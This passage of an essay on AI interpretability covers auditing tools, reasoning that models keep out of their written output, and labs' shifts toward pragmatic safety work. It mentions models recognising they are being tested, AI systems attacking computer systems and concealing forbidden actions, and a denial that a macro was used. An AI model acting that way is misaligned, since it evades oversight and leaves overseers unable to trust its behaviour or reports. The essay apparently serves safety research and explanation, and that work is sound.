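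Auditors can reduce this risk by building new tools for each model, such as a verbaliser that starts with that model's own concepts. Researchers can also plant a known objective in a copy of each new model and check whether auditors can still find it. This would reveal when tools had stopped working, but again only for objectives that people can describe.

Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The concepts may be no stranger than before, but inspectors will more often have to look for a model's plan in its activations instead of reading it in English.

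### What the laboratories are aiming for

In April 2025 Amodei called for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's more modest goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

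In December of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the team now works directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment. When it can't measure safety directly, it uses a substitute task. *Balancing rigor and utility* objects that such a task can stop tracking the real goal, and that the team hasn't explained how anyone would notice. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score shows how this can happen, since a test meant to measure good behaviour was partly measuring whether the model could tell it was being tested.

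Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. According to Lindsey, its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for bad intentions they don't express and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons are largely practical, since people need to know why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

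These changes of direction are weak evidence that partial understanding is enough, since a team may give up on full understanding only because it would take too long.

Even a correct finding from inside a model may not persuade anyone to act. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will probably need to see a model do something bad before they accept that it is dangerous. A company is unlikely to withdraw a profitable model because of a feature labelled "deception", especially when such labels are often wrong. Inspection is more persuasive when it leads to something anyone can check, such as the mistranslated training data or the line in the script denying that a macro was used.
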